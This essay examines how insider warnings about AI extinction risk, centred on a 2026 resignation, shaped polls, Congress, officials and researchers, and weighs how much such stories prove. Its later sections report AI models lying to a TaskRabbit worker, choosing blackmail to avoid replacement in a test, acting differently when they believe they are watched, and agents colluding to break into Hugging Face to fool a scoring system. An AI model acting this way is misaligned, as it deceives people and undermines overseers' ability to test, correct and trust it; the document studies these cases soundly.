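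Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as a priority. Jain compared AI with abortion. Overturning the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. On that view, a resignation would do little to make AI a priority, because it changes nothing in most people's lives. The Argument ran its poll before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's thread, so it could test this by asking the same question again now.

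### When everything happens at once

If the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, it was the net effect of everything that happened between the August and September polls, including anything that lowered concern. In that time Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his figure of 10%, Amodei published an essay, reporters went back over the Hugging Face break-in, and the backlash against data centres continued. If the warning raised concern by 5 points and some reassuring news lowered it by 2, the polls would show the same 3-point rise as if the warning had raised concern by 3 points and nothing else had changed it.

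Comparing people who had heard about the resignation with people who hadn't would not isolate the effect of the thread, because people who pay attention to AI were already more worried. In March, half of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 49% of the people who knew a great deal were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% overall. Reuters reported results from a similar question, in which 69% had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development, but it concerned the companies' views and not one researcher's exit.

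Repeating a good survey more often would make it easier to tell when opinion changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked around 1,300 Americans the same questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. A third round this autumn would show how far opinion had moved since before Coxon's post, but it could not separate the effect of the resignation from that of later summer news.

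Political scientists have a sharper method for unexpected events that occur while a survey is under way. They compare the people who answered just before the event with those who answered just after. In a comparison of 7 and 10 September, the Hugging Face break-in and the data-centre disputes would largely cancel out, because both were already known on the first date. The two groups must otherwise be similar, and they may not be if busy people tend to answer later. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,600 people in each group. A pollster with a large daily survey may already hold enough interviews from that week to try this method. The result would measure the effect of all the news around the resignation, including Hubinger's reply, and only over the first few days.

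## How insider stories reach lawmakers, officials and AI researchers

National polls include too few lawmakers, officials or AI researchers to show how these groups react to a warning. Politicians' bills, letters and speeches are dated, so one can often check what a politician wanted before an insider spoke. There are also surveys of AI researchers.

### Congress after Coxon's post

Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from lab staff, and that the reaction drew in lawmakers who seldom argue about AI. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of the post. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, wanted a special session. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate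 Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell" (Politico, quoted in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). Lichtenberg reports that in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

The leaders who set Congress's agenda were much calmer. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

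Most of the proposals lawmakers put forward that week were older than Coxon's post. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the post (Hajdari, *'A gamble with our lives': Ex-Anthropic researcher warns of AI 'catastrophe'*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran already had a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill for a federal testing programme a year earlier. The California legislature had already passed the two AI safety bills that the governor signed on 9 September, the day after the post.

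| Proposal | Before 8 September 2026 | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing programme (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced in September 2025 | Sponsors press for a vote, 15 September |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders, Casar) | Announced on 3 September | Sponsors unveil the text, 23 September |
| Bill on catastrophic risks (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Under discussion by late July | Talks at a standstill, 29 September |
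| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, Obernolte) | Existing bipartisan proposal | Trahan revises it, by 4 December |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | None reported | Introduced by 4 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | None reported | Discussion draft, by 4 December |

Reporters credit the third row to Coxon more often than any other. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, repeats an account from Semafor's unnamed sources, who said the resignation had largely motivated the bill. The News International went further in *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), writing that the post had brought the three senators together. But Reuters reported that by late July John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already spent "quite a while" on the legislation. The accounts are compatible if the resignation sped up a slow negotiation.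 OpenAI was also pushing, and on 9 September it emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation.

If the post sped up the negotiation, the effect was brief. The sources had expected the bill to be introduced within about a week, but by 11 September the senators were disagreeing over how far it should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). They then debated whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Before the end of the month, Cruz and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, said no committee would take up the bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

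The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further than the senators' draft. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems showing certain warning signs, such as an ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

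By December, Congress had passed none of these proposals, but the proposed bills had become stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills, the last three in the table. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Coxon asked for, because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. It had one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

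Nobody has shown how much of this is due to insiders. The December drafts also followed three months of news about break-ins, an election that gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and lobbying by the companies.

### An occasion to act

A story can change what a politician does without changing what the politician believes. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens, based on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. Advocates often have a solution ready years before anyone wants it. They wait for a problem to become prominent or for the political mood to change, then attach their solution to it. Kingdon called these moments policy windows, and they usually close quickly.

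A senator might sincerely support twenty bills but have the time and favours to push only three, with an AI bill twelfth on the list. If a researcher then resigns, reporters start asking about AI, and constituents phone the office, the AI bill could move up to second. The senator would then actively sponsor it, even though they think extinction is exactly as likely as before.

Sanders fits this description well. He had announced the bill before the post, and when he unveiled the text he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, mentioned the resignations and models breaking out of their labs, then pointed to the existing bill.

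Lawmakers who doubt an insider's predictions can still support action on AI. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported creating a special committee on AI, because otherwise their own staff would have to spend time learning about it.

Opponents of a warning can also use the attention it attracts. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic must pause its stock market flotation until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. The flotation went ahead in November, the Associated Press reported. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario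 Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". Both Sacks and Moreno treated the warnings as a problem with Anthropic, which was not what Coxon intended.

Checking who co-sponsored the older AI bills after 8 September could partly separate persuasion from opportunity. According to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), dozens of AI bills were already before Congress by the following week, and Congress records the date each co-sponsor joins. If members who had never spoken about AI signed on, that would suggest something had changed their minds or their priorities. It would still be hard to tell whether that was the resignation, the July break-in or OpenAI's email.

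### Stories and data in experiments with policymakers

Several researchers have run controlled experiments on real policymakers, which can separate the effect of a story from that of other events happening at the same time. The most relevant is a field experiment on AI policy that Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff published in 2023. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, others offered expert information, and a control version described the think tank. Legislators who received either the story or the expert information were about 30% more likely than the control group to engage, for example by clicking a link, and the two worked about equally well. The experiment measured attention, and it gives little support to the idea that stories get more of it from legislators than expertise does. However, an email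 from a think tank is very different from a post with 169 million views.

Two experiments on health policy tested more than whether a story gets attention. In one, Ross Brownson and colleagues (2011) sent briefs on breast cancer screening to legislators, legislative staff and executive officials in six states. Half the briefs centred on data and half on a woman's story, and each type came with either state or local figures. Staff members said they were most likely to use the story with state figures, while legislators preferred the data with state figures. This difference may well not hold up, because only 291 people responded, about 24 for each combination of job and brief, and they were predicting their own behaviour.

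Jeff Niederdeppe, Sungjong Roh and Caitlin Dreisbach (2016) tested messages about neighbourhoods without good food shops on 496 state legislators. Some read about one person's difficulties and others about a whole community's. Half of each group also saw a map showing how common such neighbourhoods were. The story about one person did worst when shown without the map. It prompted more counterarguments, probably because legislators could blame the individual. Adding the map removed that disadvantage. Charity donors, by contrast, gave less when they saw statistics beside Rokia's story, but they were deciding whether to help one child, not whether a problem needs a law. By analogy, an insider who wants legislation might do better with a lawmaker by describing one alarming test and saying how often such things happen.

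Systematic evidence can also change policy without a story. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini (2021) worked with the governments of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and invited some mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters one to two years later. These were close to ideal conditions for evidence to change policy, because the letters are cheap, the evidence is clear and few people feel strongly about them.

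Data is less persuasive where politicians have already taken sides. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish local politicians figures on how satisfied people were with two service providers, one public and one private. Politicians tended to read the figures in favour of whichever sector they preferred, and more figures strengthened this tendency. Lawmakers have only partly taken sides on extinction by AI. In September 2026 most had no fixed position, but Democrats already supplied most of the calls for action. If the parties harden their positions, both insiders' stories and expert surveys will probably have less effect on those who disagree.

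Politicians also respond to evidence of what voters want. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexicans about a spending proposal and sent each district's results to a random half of the members of the state's House of Representatives. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. An insider's warning could therefore reach a lawmaker through frightened voters, even if the lawmaker never reads it. But voters would have to care enough for a politician to notice, and few ranked AI among their top issues before September.

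### What officials say moved them

Senior executive branch officials were more hostile to Coxon than Congress was. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop. He described the post as all the existing fears coming together in one well-written tweet. Michael had a stake in the matter, since his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

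President Trump wrote on 14 September that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Two weeks later he signed an order making "Super Intelligence", Coxon's name for the danger, the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

Yet the administration kept adding controls. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a new body, led by the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. By early December it had told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. According to Hashim and colleagues, the administration was by then in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This seems to continue earlier policy, since the White House had described a voluntary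 framework for reviewing models to a few companies in August. Officials can regulate AI because they are worried about hacking or China and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

Officials more rarely say on the record that something an insider said or wrote made a difference. Three earlier cases come fairly close, but in each the official claimed less than a headline writer might.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a paper by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* tells a story of the next few years in which AI automates its own development and may escape human control. Vance said he worried about such things, but doubted that the United States could pause if China did not. He never said that the paper had changed his mind, and even if it raised his concern, it does not seem to have altered his policy.

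Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an institute for testing advanced AI in October 2023. In the same speech he quoted a statement from that May in which hundreds of AI experts, including the heads of the leading labs, called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He also told people not to lose sleep over it. The statement was a single sentence with no anecdote, and its authority came from the number and standing of the people who had signed it.

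The third account concerns President Biden, who signed an order on AI safety in October 2023. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen demonstrations of fake images and cloned voices, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Reed said that if Biden had not been concerned before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. This is an aide's impression, and Biden may already have been concerned, but it suggests that a film can give an official a vivid picture of AI risk as easily as a lab can.

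Hawley and Blumenthal made the clearest statement about 2026. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted by Solender, they wrote that recent incidents of AI agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. In the quoted passage, they attribute the change to these incidents, which companies and outside evaluators had documented, and don't mention a resignation. The senators were presumably describing other people's doubts, because they had introduced their bill ten months before the Hugging Face attack.

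### Whether AI researchers follow stories, arguments or progress

AI researchers can judge much of an insider's story for themselves, and many have access to the same models. The largest survey of their views dates from autumn 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. On one question, about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

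The two figures differ because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. Headlines can make the field sound alarmed by reporting the mean or fairly calm by reporting the median, but neither figure shows how widely researchers disagree. About 15% of the people contacted took part, so the result also depends on whether worried researchers were more likely to respond.

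The survey provides a rough test of whether famous warnings changed researchers' views. AI Impacts had asked the same question in 2022, before ChatGPT and before Hinton left Google, and the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% then too. Over the same period, the date by which researchers as a group expected an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The comparison is loose, because the 2023 survey covered more conferences and because people who think a risk is small but real may write 5%. Still, it suggests that progress in AI affected researchers' forecasts more than warnings from respected colleagues did.

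Experts who know more about AI safety research tend to be more concerned about AI risk. In Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, whose reactions to four texts barely differed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and not being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But concern may come first, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety than people who find the subject silly. Field measured familiarity and concern in the same survey, so we can't tell from it which came first.

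A small study suggests that explaining the arguments may do little to change people's minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk, mostly specialists, and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics understood the arguments well by the end but still weren't persuaded. The institute also looked for future events that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best candidate was an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and this was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

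The researchers who spoke up after Coxon's post fit this pattern. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He was already concerned in 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone.

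Coxon may have had more influence on what researchers were willing to do in public. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill by name, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Supporting a ban on what one's employer is trying to build is a bigger step than signing July's request for tools to slow development, which had roughly 1,400 signatures by The Next Web's count. But none of the statements Cappelletti quotes mentions Coxon, and these employees could not have endorsed the bill in July because it did not yet exist.

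## How much an insider's story proves

Lawmakers can have good reasons to act on a warning without knowing how strong the evidence behind it is, but anyone deciding whether to believe the warning needs to know. The standard measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

### The likelihood ratio

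Suppose, with invented numbers, that a former employee accuses an AI company of hiding a failed safety test. If the company did hide one, there is a 60% chance that somebody would say so in public. If it didn't, there is still a 2% chance that somebody would make the accusation, by mistake or out of spite. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 2 = 30. A reader who had put the chance of a cover-up at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, should multiply those odds by the ratio:

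new odds = 1/9 × 30 = 30 to 9

That is a probability of 30 ÷ 39, or 77%.

Now suppose the company is so unpopular that somebody would accuse it of a cover-up half the time even if there were none. The ratio falls to 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and the reader's estimate should rise only from 10% to about 12%. The same accusation is much weaker evidence here because somebody would often have made it anyway.

People often forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, an online discussion of whether AI systems will secretly pursue their own goals, one participant had come to think the arguments for this were flimsy. The participant urged readers to ask whether the observations behind their belief were much more likely if it was true than if it was false.

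### Somebody nearly always quits

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading labs employ 5,000 people, and that even when the danger from AI is low, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting with a public warning in the next few years. Nobody has measured the real figures. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or 0.7%, so the chance of at least one such resignation is 99.3%.

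Suppose each person is three times as likely to quit in public if the danger is high. At least one resignation is then practically certain if the danger is high and 99.3% likely if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 100 ÷ 99.3, or about 1.007, so a reader who started with a 10% probability of high danger should end at 10.1%. The news that someone quit is therefore almost no evidence of high danger, even if the person is sincere and well informed.

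The total number of resignations can be much more informative. With these figures, we would expect about 5 if the danger is low and 15 if it is high.

| What the reader learns | Chance if danger is low | Chance if danger is high | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 person quit in public | 99.3% | almost 100% | 1.007 |
| Exactly 5 did | 18% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| Exactly 10 did | 1.8% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
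| Exactly 15 did | 0.02% | 10% | about 650 |

Five public resignations could lead to five alarming news stories, yet in this example they are strong evidence that the danger is low. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable exits or mass statements since 2023, but that count can't be placed in the table because nobody knows how many to expect in an industry where nothing is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. But one resignation may encourage others, so a cluster of them is weaker evidence than the table indicates.

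### The people who say nothing

Some insiders who want to warn the public have strong reasons not to. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up shares worth at least 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would release former employees from the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies to end such agreements. They pointed out that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

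These filters make silence hard to interpret, but they also make a single warning more informative. In the example, if nine out of ten people who would have spoken keep quiet, the chance of at least one public resignation falls to 39% when the danger is low and 78% when it is high. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.007 to about 2, enough to raise a reader's probability that the danger is high from 10% to 18%.

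That calculation assumes that the filters silence the same proportion of people whether the danger is high or low. They probably silence some people more than others. Long-serving senior staff tend to have the most shares and know the most, so the public hears disproportionately from people like Coxon, who had no vested shares in Anthropic. A warning from someone with a lot to lose is rarer, which is one reason it is stronger evidence.

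### What adds weight

Several witnesses are stronger evidence than one if they saw different things. If three independent accounts each have a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If all three people are repeating what they heard at the same meeting, the ratio is still 3. Hubinger's and Marks's support for Coxon falls somewhere between these two cases.

Seniority is harder to weigh as evidence. Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who can see models that the public can't. Marks observed that more senior staff are more worried, which would fit this argument if they worry because they know more. But people who were already worried about AI founded Anthropic, and many of its longest-serving staff presumably joined because they were worried too. In that case, senior staff would be more worried even if they had learned nothing alarming on the job.

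Specific claims are stronger evidence than vague ones when somebody can check them. Someone who invents a meeting on a particular date risks being contradicted by the people who were supposedly there, so false claims of that kind should be rarer. A false report that unnamed executives are privately afraid would be very hard to expose.

The best support for an insider's story is confirmation from someone who would rather deny it. OpenAI, for example, had little reason to say its own agents had broken into another company's systems unless they had.

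### "Receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots"

Coxon's critics focused on how vague the thread was. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had shared no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected the thread to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because the thread revealed nothing new about their practices.

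This is a fair objection to the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are acting irresponsibly, which documents could have supported. Forlini went a little too far in saying that Coxon offered the public nothing to act on, because the thread raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models. Forlini also saw one advantage in the lack of detail, since other researchers may find it easier to speak if nobody expects them to bring proof.

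Coxon's other main claim was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Documents matter less here, because these people can say what they believe. Hubinger and Marks did so under their own names, and Axios reported that dozens of people it talked to inside the companies sounded increasingly frightened. A staff survey would show how common the belief is, but there is no serious doubt that many hold it.

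However, the belief is only indirect evidence that the danger is real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of lab staff would believe in a serious risk of extinction if there was one, and that 40% would believe in it even if there wasn't, because the labs attract people who already think that way. The likelihood ratio of the belief is then 80 ÷ 40 = 2. A reader who starts out thinking the risk is 10% likely to be real, and becomes certain of what the staff believe, should end at about 18%. Leaked emails in which executives admit to being frightened would not raise that estimate further, because they would only confirm the belief again.

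The reader would learn more from the staff's reasons for the belief, such as test results or failed attempts to control a model. Those reasons are evidence about the danger itself, and people outside the labs can examine them. The surveys of AI researchers discussed earlier also report beliefs without the reasons for them, but they at least include people who don't work at the labs.

### Possible and common

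Stories about what a model did are different, because the event can be direct evidence. A single confirmed case of a model lying proves that models can lie, but it is almost no evidence of how often they do. A tester who shows one bad run without saying how many runs there were may have seen the behavior in every second attempt or once in a million.

The absence of cases is also limited evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 100 runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still plausibly be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would produce 100 clean runs about one time in twenty. If it then handled a million similar situations for a company, it could fail in 30,000 of them.

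Larger samples give more precise estimates, but only for the conditions they cover. Newport notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. These results are compatible because a long, lightly supervised hacking exercise gives a model very different opportunities to cause harm than ordinary coding does.

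Showing that something is possible matters most when people had thought it impossible, or when even one occurrence would be disastrous. But a story can show only that the steps it contains are possible. If a model breaks out of a test, that proves a model can do so, but not that one could gather resources, resist being shut down or kill anyone.

### The drone that never flew

In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, who was in a position to know, told a conference a detailed story about a drone that killed its operator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes a version from the organisers' summary. In that version, the designers taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and the drone then destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using to call off its attacks.

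None of these details helped anyone check the story. The War Zone noted at the time that it was unclear when the test had happened or what kind of simulation it was. It also asked why designers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of making that impossible.

The Air Force denied the story, but The War Zone noted that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at one base, so the denial alone was not decisive. Hamilton's retraction, described in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), was much stronger evidence against the story.

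The story therefore no longer described something that had happened. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see why. He may be right, because a system that earns points for destroying targets can earn more by removing whatever stops it. But the drone story adds nothing to that argument. Whoever invents a thought experiment chooses how it ends, so the ending is no more likely if real drones would behave that way than if they wouldn't.

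### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

In March 2023, OpenAI's report on the safety of GPT-4 described how the model had persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. The story spread as an example of an AI manipulating a human to get past a barrier.

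The group that ran the test, which later became METR, published a partly redacted transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. It shows that people did a good deal of the work:

- The testers' instructions told the model to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a TaskRabbit account and a false name.
- The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf.
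- When the model got stuck on a CAPTCHA and planned to hand it to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker again.

But the model came up with the lie itself. After the worker's question, it reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The published transcript contains no instruction to do this, though the testers did not publish the exact wording of their instructions. The worker solved two CAPTCHAs, but the second solution arrived too late, and the testers ended the exercise there.

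The story still shows that in 2023 a model could tell a useful lie without anyone suggesting it, which is its most important part. But GPT-4 did not plan the whole thing by itself, as the story had implied, and one run cannot show how often a model would lie. The correction has not spread as far as the story. AI Incident Database's *GPT-4 Reportedly Posed as Blind Person to Convince Human to Complete CAPTCHA* still describes the episode without mentioning the researcher's help.

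### Claude and the blackmail email

A month after first reporting that Claude Opus 4 had tried blackmail in a test, Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic misalignment*. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the main version, its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction.

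The researchers deliberately made blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that his superiors could not be reached. The researchers also kept rewriting the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

Unlike the CAPTCHA testers, they then repeated the test 100 times per model and varied the conditions. The table shows how often three of the models chose blackmail.

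| Version of the test | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of replacement and conflicting goal | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% | 78% | about 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that the models did not blackmail people just because they had the chance, so the pressures in the scenario must have caused the blackmail. Models from other companies behaved the same way, which is telling because the researchers had not adjusted the scenario for them. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate to 37%, which is still alarming.

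None of these rates estimates how often an AI assistant would blackmail its employer in a real office. Anthropic knew of no real case, and its researchers thought the exact scenarios unlikely to occur. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a critic whose test suggested that the models' self-preservation depended on a single line in the instructions. The critic added that this was worrying too, because many real-world instructions will be badly written.

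The researchers also asked Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. This suggests that tests could understate the problem, although what a model says about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. But Anthropic declined to report full results for Haiku 4.5 when it released the model, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so the company did not trust them to show how the model would act in a real emergency.

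Anthropic's follow-up also contains better evidence of improvement. Training an experimental model on examples very similar to the test reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding the reasoning behind the good choices reduced it to 3%. The company got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. That makes it less likely that the models had merely learned to recognise one scenario, though Anthropic says its checks can't rule out that a model would take catastrophic action.

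The story's central fact about Opus 4 still holds, and it comes with a measured rate and a clear account of the conditions. But in late 2026 the story is out of date as a description of Claude's current behavior.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders have examined the July 2026 attack more closely than the other three stories. At first, OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from the company and read or analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

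Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and showed that it was larger and stranger than the short version of the story. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

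The investigators corrected the account of the agents' motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, and less to steal the answers. Cotra also told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the agents kept working together after they had found the answers. The corrected motive arguably makes the story more worrying, since an agent that tries to deceive its graders is harder to test than one that copies answers.

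The investigators listed several limits to their work. OpenAI set the dates they could look at and could remove non-public information from the report, although they said it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

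*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter criticized OpenAI for accepting credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

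Even so, this story held up almost entirely when people checked it. The company, people in the victim's field and outside investigators all treat the break-in as fact. The investigators kept their findings separate from the question of what the break-in means for the future. One of them gave a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Readers can accept the report's findings and disagree with that view.

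### Do AI safety researchers rely too much on anecdotes?

Stories like these have influenced research as well as news coverage, and some scientists think AI safety researchers rely on them too much. The best-known critique is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. It compares studies of scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

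Those attempts produced vivid anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But researchers mostly noted down the most impressive moments, and didn't work out how often an ape would produce a sensible phrase by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and interest and funding collapsed.

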